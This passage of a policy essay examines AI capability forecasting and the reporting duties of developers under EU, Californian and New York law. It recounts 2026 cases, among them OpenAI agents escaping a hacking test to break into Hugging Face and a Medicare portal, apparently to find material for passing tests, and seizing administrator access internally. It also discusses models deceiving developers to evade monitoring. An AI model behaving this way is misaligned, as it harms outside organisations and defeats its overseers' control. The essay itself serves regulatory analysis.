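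Some forecasts work under narrow conditions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability appear at a lower level of general capability. Researchers have used this to predict whether an ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. A regulator could ask for such a test before a large training run, but a developer's next model may use more than four times the compute of its current one.

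Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for warnings within a single training run. He trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and tracked when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. An internal component that attends to the previous word formed first. It gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, while the best signal from the models' overall error gave only 50. Howe then settled on a forecasting rule and tested it unchanged on 20 new runs in two unfamiliar set-ups. It predicted the time correctly in 19 of them.

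He also tried to make his own rule fail. In an artificial language where the component was useful for another purpose, it formed in all ten models that could not learn the ability, so the rule gave a false alarm for each one. When he combined the component with an early sign in the model's behaviour, the false alarms disappeared. The testing is unusually careful, but the paper is a single-author preprint about tiny models and an ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for planning a cyberattack, so a regulator can't yet ask developers to watch for one.

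### How well recent trends held

Most forecasts that regulators see extend a trend in test results. METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, has risen steeply for years, but the measured rate depends on the start date. METR calculated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The newer set lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR then reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short.

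METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, they would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 over the next nine months. They grew about sixfold, according to a January 2026 note by one of the method's main developers at METR. The forecast correctly predicted growth, but anyone who planned around it would have prepared too slowly.

AISI has had a similar experience with cyberattacks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it looked fairly solid. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend or an isolated break, and says its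 evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. It also found that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimates, so forecasts tied to product launches may miss some of these changes.

Other measures have moved even faster. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from about 0.5% in March 2026, when ARC Prize released the test, to 62.7% in September. Extrapolation would have been little help, because there was hardly any trend in March, and because gains have to slow eventually on a test where scores cannot exceed 100%.

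Experts have also been too cautious about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Sarma and colleagues report that between two large surveys a year apart, experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Describing the same achievement differently in the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first date moved. Nobody knows how accurate AGI forecasts are, because none can be checked yet.

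### From a doubling time to a date

If a trend continues, a regulator can estimate how long it has before a system reaches a threshold:

months to threshold = doubling time in months × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed to reach the threshold. If the best system has a time horizon of 4 hours and the threshold is 32 hours, the time horizon must grow eightfold, which takes three doublings. The table shows how long that would take and how far below the threshold a regulator would have to act to avoid a crossing between reviews.

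| Doubling time | Time from 4 to 32 hours | Level at which to act with annual reviews | Level at which to act with quarterly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 4 hours | 19 hours |
| 89 days | About 9 months | 2 hours | 16 hours |

With an 89-day doubling time, a system measured at 4 hours in one annual review crosses the threshold about three months before the next. Annual reviews can therefore protect the public only if officials act on systems far below the threshold, many of which may never become dangerous. Quarterly reviews allow a much smaller margin. Both margins would need to be wider in practice, because these figures don't include time for the regulator to read the results or for the developer to build safeguards.

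Sarma and colleagues similarly think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends.

Under the formula, overstating the current level by 25% makes the crossing seem about a third of a doubling closer, or five to six weeks at a four-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further away the crossing is, because it applies to every remaining doubling. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, the expected time for an eightfold increase fell from 24 months to about 14.

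Even if the trend holds perfectly, a very uncertain measurement can make the forecast unreliable. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, covers about three and a half doublings. With a four-month doubling time, the date on which such a model's successors would reach a given threshold is uncertain by about 14 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays that date by a similar amount, because the model's 80% horizon is only about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the stricter requirement doesn't change how fast models approach the threshold.

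### The forecasts that the EU code requires

Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers already have to divide each serious risk into tiers and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. A company whose best model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack might, for example, have to estimate when it will have one that can attack well-defended targets alone. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, each developer's safety framework, the document describing how it manages these risks, must also set out its forecasting methods. METR's (2025) template for such frameworks includes a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

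The duty applies before the company has built the model, when nobody can test it yet. It also makes the developer write down a forecast that outsiders with access to the document can later compare with what happened. But each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies' forecasts may describe different abilities. A company that has reached its top tier may have nothing left to forecast until it adds another.

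The European Commission discussed these forecasts in 2026 with a taskforce of the companies that have signed the code. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants at the taskforce's third meeting considered ways of producing the forecasts, including combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, which covers the 17 July meeting, mentions no further work on them. The safety discussion at that meeting dealt with monitoring models in use and with developers that want to advance because a competitor has released something unsafe.

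A combined forecast would draw on more information and might let companies contribute without revealing their plans. It could also hide the earliest expected date, which a regulator most needs to know. If five developers expect to reach a tier in 6, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, the median is 24 months, but the first dangerous model is expected in six. The Commission would need to see the earliest estimate as well as the median. For either number to be useful, the companies would first have to agree on what the tier means.

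### Should a forecast trigger a notice?

A forecast is a much better basis for requiring early notice than for banning a model. The trend may not continue, and the developer may have picked one that suits it, so a forecast is weak grounds for a ban. But a mistaken notice does little harm, and waiting for proof that a system has crossed the threshold uses up the time the notice was meant to provide.

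The main weakness is that the developer makes the forecast. A company that wants to avoid attention can choose a long period, an old set of tasks or a slow doubling time, and defend each choice. A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the calculation in advance and requiring the shortest doubling time that the data reasonably support. Suppose the threshold is 32 hours, the current level is 6 hours, and developers must give notice nine months before they expect to cross. The expected wait is about 17 months at a seven-month doubling time, just under 10 at four months and 7 at 89 days. Only the 89-day doubling time would require notice now, so a developer free to choose a slower one could stay silent.

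Regulators should also keep the old forecasts and compare them with the results. A developer repeatedly surprised by its own models would have to use a wider margin. This would gradually build the record of accuracy that AI forecasting lacks, although regulators would learn little at first from a few forecasts a year from each company.

No calculation of this kind will predict a sudden break in the trend. The rule therefore needs a second trigger that requires a developer to notify the regulator whenever a result is well above its forecast range, even if the system is still below the threshold. If AISI's February trend had been Anthropic's own forecast, Anthropic would have had to notify the regulator of Mythos Preview's cyber results.

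## What must be reported, to whom and how soon?

A surprising test result can warn a regulator only if the developer reports it. Developers report to governments in three main ways. They send a capability notice when a system has reached a threshold or is about to, whether or not anyone has been harmed. They send an incident report after a harmful or dangerous event. They also send periodic reports, either on a schedule, such as every three months, or with each release.

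Most of the short deadlines, which range from one to fifteen days, apply to incidents. The main exception is in the EU, where developers have two weeks to give notice that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. In practice, the amount of computation used in training triggers this requirement, rather than the model's test results.

### The duties side by side

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other duties in the table already apply. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

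| Duty and trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 52:** model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities (in practice, the compute threshold) | European Commission | Two weeks after the model meets it, or after it becomes known that it will | Generally not covered if the model never goes on the EU market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
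| **EU, Article 55:** serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Disputed for models in testing | As above |
| **EU code of practice:** serious incident | As above | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Disputed for models in testing | None of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
| **California, SB 53:** critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Covered | $1 million per violation |
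| **SB 53:** incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Covered | As above |
| **SB 53:** assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Covered | As above |
| **SB 53:** release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Before or at release | Not covered | As above |
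| **New York, RAISE Act:** critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Covered | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **RAISE Act:** incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Covered | As above |
| **RAISE Act:** assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same New York office | Every three months | Covered | As above |
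| **RAISE Act:** release of a new or modified model | The public | Before or at release | Not covered | As above |

The penalties differ greatly. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, while one violation in California carries a penalty of at most $1 million. California's penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Legislators in California and New York lowered the penalties late in the process. A California State Assembly analysis records a cut from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's reductions from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts.

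California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a frontier model, but New York gives developers a fifth of the time that California does for most incident reports. Developers therefore can't infer the deadlines in Illinois's SB 315 from the shared definition.

### The European two-week notice

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the two-week notice period starts when a model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", so the European Commission should often receive the notice before the developer finishes the model. In an earlier example, 10,000 chips took about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run three times as large would take about 70 days on the same chips. If a developer knows the size of the run when it reserves the chips, it must give notice within two weeks of reserving them. Even a developer that claims it did not know until the run crossed the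 threshold must give notice by day 37, about halfway through training.

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For now this is mainly an estimate of compute, and halfway through training there may be no useful test results. Officials learn that a large model is coming and who is building it, but not what it will be able to do. Article 52 also doesn't require a second notice if the same model later becomes much more capable through new tools or further training.

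If the Commission discovers a model that its developer should have reported, it can designate the model itself. It must also keep an up-to-date public list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for the first list, and by early December 2026 there was no clear sign that the Commission had published one. A claim that the Commission designated three models in May 2026 appeared on a website of doubtful reliability and deserves little weight without a supporting Commission document. Outsiders could use a public list to notice when a well-known model was missing, and without one they cannot easily tell whether a developer gave notice.

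### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
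- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test, enters another company's network and deletes files, causing $2 million in damage. Nobody is hurt, nobody has tampered with the model's weights, and the damage is far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth heading is probably the only one that would require the developer to report it. The developer's lawyers could argue that even this heading doesn't apply, because the agent exploited a badly configured network without deceiving anyone, or because the break-in didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

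SB 53's drafters deliberately narrowed the definition. The California State Assembly analysis says late changes limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Developers therefore don't have to report every odd event in a laboratory, and officials have fewer reports to read. But if someone stole a dangerous model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the law until it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

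New York's definition is almost the same. The bigger difference is when the deadline starts. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The New York wording, quoted in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

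If an engineer finds alarming logs on day 1 and the company's investigation confirms an incident on day 20, the California deadline may not arrive until day 35. In New York, the developer would have to report by day 4 if the logs alone supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. New York's wording is better for a regulator because a developer can't extend the deadline by investigating slowly. It will also produce more false alarms and some incomplete first reports, though both states let developers amend their reports later.

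When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority may know nothing about AI. In New York, the developer must still report the incident to the new AI office within 72 hours, according to Wiley.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until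 it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The code's five-day category would fit the agent that deleted files much better than anything in SB 53, because it doesn't require an injury. But a company that hasn't signed the code has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow, and might reasonably think three weeks was not an undue delay.

The public will see little of what developers report. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public disclosure, though officials can pass them to other parts of government. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, and New York's office must do so from January 2028. Researchers may be able to count incidents from these summaries, but not check whether a particular company reported a particular event.

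### Reports on a schedule and at release

Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another "reasonable schedule" and tell the state in writing. New York fixes the interval at three months. These reports are the closest that either state comes to supervising models before release.

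The summaries depend on the developer's own assessments. A company that runs a thorough test in February must summarise it. But if its risk management framework doesn't require another test until autumn, it may have nothing new to summarise in May or August, even if staff have improved the model every week. Officials see only the summary, so they may not be able to tell whether a reassuring result came from a weak test.

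A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. California's deadline is "before, or concurrently with" release, so officials may read the report on the same day as customers. A model counts as released when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A model that stays inside the company therefore never requires a public report, however capable it becomes.

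New York will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years with their addresses, owners and points of contact. The statement will not describe what their models can do, but it will help officials reach a developer quickly.

### When ability rises and nothing goes wrong

According to the findings in California's SB 53, one reason for incident reporting is that it helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. The New York State Senate text contains nearly the same sentence. But neither state's definition of an incident includes the emergence of a capability.

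Suppose that on 5 January 2027 a developer finds, after a round of post-training, that an internal model can now break into well-defended networks without human help. The model has not harmed or deceived anyone, so the developer has no incident to report in California or New York. If it sent its last summary on internal use at the end of December, the next is due at the end of March, about 12 weeks after the discovery. If it decides to release the model in February, the public transparency report will come before that summary.

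In the EU, the developer may have notified the Commission a year earlier, when it knew the model would pass the compute threshold. The Act requires the developer to keep assessing the model's risks, but it does not require a separate notice about the new ability. Signatories of the code must update their full report only if they judge that the change undermines their earlier case for the model's safety. If this is a new model that the developer has never put on the European market, these duties may not apply.

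One way the American laws could still produce a capability notice is through a large developer's own published framework. The developer must comply with it and can be fined if it doesn't. If the developer promised there to tell the state within a week of reaching a threshold, breaking the promise would be a violation. But the developer could remove the promise later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

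New York's office can also make rules, which according to Wiley may include "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could perhaps use this power to require capability notices without a new statute. A developer might challenge such a rule in court because the legislature chose to define incidents but not capability thresholds. The extent of the power will remain unclear until the office tries to use it this way.

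### What the federal government asks for

President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to requiring capability notices than the state laws that followed. It directed companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to keep the federal government informed of their training plans, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. Those results could have revealed a new ability before any incident. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

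The federal government now relies on developers to cooperate by submitting models for review before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports Brockman's account that the government asked for no changes. She also notes that the review is voluntary and expressly not a preclearance, so developers can release a model without it and can't claim official approval if they complete it.

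On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with good access might well notice a jump in a model's abilities. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that kept the auditor's findings to itself would not break any law by departing from the accord.

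### Asking the developer

A regulator can also request information rather than wait for a report. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets it request documents and any other information it needs to check a provider's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can bring the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rules.

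Constantin notes that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Officials may therefore know from a two-week notice that a powerful model is coming, but be unable to test it before release unless the developer agrees.

The Commission first used its power to request information in late August, probably on the 24th. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer at a firm that represents providers, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by the 26th.

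The Commission sent one set of questions to leading developers, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

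OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient.

On Friday 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions about these incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that officials asked how the companies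 had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The second problem is more troubling, because a shorter deadline can make a company report sooner only if it has noticed the incident. A regulator would have to ask companies about monitoring as well as incidents, as the Commission did.

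The Commission may open formal proceedings next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed people who expected this to happen that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. The Act exempts some research, and the models were in testing when they attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission will have the least power to ask about the most capable systems during the months when only their developers can use them.

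### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can also learn about a model from independent scientists. According to The Brussels Times, it has appointed a 60-member scientific panel for a two-year term to advise on matters such as systemic risks, evaluation methods and model classification. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel can do this before anyone has been harmed. The alert must give reasons, and the Commission can respond by requesting information, evaluating the model or designating it. A panel member who saw a small model match the leading models on a hacking test could start the process, even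 if the small model's training compute was far below the threshold.

But the panel needs evidence, and its members mostly have the same access as other scientists. They can test public models but may find no trace of a model that a company uses only internally. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it would need some grounds for suspicion to know what to ask for. Alerts are therefore most useful for public models that officials have overlooked.

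### Complaints and whistleblowers

Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider under Article 89. They may be the first to notice that an update has made the model more capable or less careful, because they run it every day. But the provider controls their access to the model and what they pay for it, which could make them reluctant to complain. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a reporting channel for these businesses and a separate tool for whistleblowers.

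Employees can see much more than customers. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that their company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but they don't have to wait for an incident. In the January example, an engineer who thought the new hacking ability was dangerous could lawfully report it to the Attorney General that evening, although the company could wait until the end of March.

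Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee can show that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The main whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and sees an alarming result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis, although contractors may do some of the testing. New York's final act has no whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute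 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Outside audits

An auditor could check whether a developer's reports are complete, which a regulator can't do by reading them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give a young industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not include the requirement, and New York's legislators dropped theirs too.

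Both states still require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in each transparency report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently satisfy the second requirement by stating that none were. Customers and journalists might object, but the law wouldn't require the company to act on their objections.

The EU expects more. Virkkunen described testing by external experts as an obligation for very capable models, and the August requests asked developers how they were meeting it. However, the developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides how much the evaluator can see. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories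 want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

The AI Office is considering a closer form of inspection. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The questions include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, whether they should hear in advance about new training methods, and how long a developer could delay publishing their findings. An evaluator with that access could learn of a new ability within days. For now these are only questions for a workshop, and the document doesn't propose requiring evaluators to report their findings to the AI Office.

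## How quickly were capabilities and incidents disclosed in 2026?

In 2026 developers mostly decided for themselves when to disclose a new capability or an incident, because few legal deadlines clearly applied. Delays ranged from about a day to three months or more. The table gives the dates for the main cases, with blank cells where the accounts discussed below give no date.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to an authority | Public disclosure |
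|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra may have reached OpenAI's Critical cyber level | | 6 August | | 7 August |
| OpenAI confirms that Astra is at the Critical level | | | | 1 September |
| OpenAI claims an automated research intern | | | | 6 September |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | August | | | 17 September |
| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | From April | | | 30 July |
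| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Prime Minister |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | 20 September | | By 25 September |
| Test incidents at Meta and Google | | | | After late July |

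The column for notice to an authority is nearly empty, but authorities may still have been told. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a spokesperson who said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but it gives no date. Virkkunen has said OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports in the EU, but the dates of those reports are not public either. Outsiders can therefore measure how soon the public learned of a case much better than how soon officials did.

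### Astra and the Critical threshold

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It said so publicly the next day, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised to let unnamed government agencies test the model. No incident law required this statement, because nobody had been harmed. The EU's two-week notice depends in practice on training compute.

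OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began the rollout on 3 September. An official who acted on the first statement had 27 days before customers started to get access, compared with two days for one who waited for confirmation.

It is less clear when the ability first appeared. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on the Hugging Face case that another model in the Astra family had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, 18 days before the conclusion about Astra. This is weak evidence of what Astra could do, because the two models had different post-training and the agents reused material left by earlier agents. But a regulator told of it in July would have had good reason to ask about the rest of the family.

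OpenAI made the Critical judgement itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks on known software flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, so the published evidence does not quite establish that Astra met it. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading, but another company could have used the same gap in the evidence to justify the opposite verdict.

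The US government reviewed Astra before release, though the review was voluntary. AISI also tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off and, according to TNW, reported the results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own earlier test of a similar tendency, the ranking was reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but people who relied on OpenAI's announcement would have seen only the reassuring result.

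### Automated AI research

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these percentages. It also found no sustained doubling of its research speed.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because the tasks it leads still take time. A regulator would need both figures, since the first could sound alarming and the second reassuring.

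The main outside check came two months later, with METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. This is not the same as research speed, and the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the pace of improvement had doubled.

On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and METR's study covered only Anthropic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

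"Intern" does not correspond to any level in OpenAI's framework, whose "High" threshold for AI self-improvement describes a very good mid-career research engineer. An official who read the announcement would have learned that OpenAI was making progress, but not how close it was to the threshold for the stronger safeguards it had promised.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. They were apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

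Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found their connection to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

That is a delay of one day if counted from 20 July, but OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut it down, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the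 intrusion began.

OpenAI told the service's supplier about the software flaw on 6 July. Security teams have long reported flaws to suppliers, but nobody seems to have treated the agents' behaviour as something to report. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Act's reporting duties already existed in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's post.

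METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the alerts of May, June and early July, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge when it should have noticed.

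### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company noticed the breach only because it reviewed billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released on 23 November.

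OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in by the usual dates, or 83 if both dates are in the same time zone. The company took about 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

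The notice was an e-mail to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, kept for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail. By then a minister's adviser had suggested briefing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A faster report from OpenAI would have removed most of the delay, but not the days the government took to pass the message on.

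The documents also show why telling an authority may not speed up public disclosure. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Officials may need time to close a flaw before criminals hear of it, but they may also want to avoid embarrassment. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September, 14 days after the e-mail.

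At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that the break-in might never have been discovered without the company's e-mail.

### How the delays compare with the deadlines

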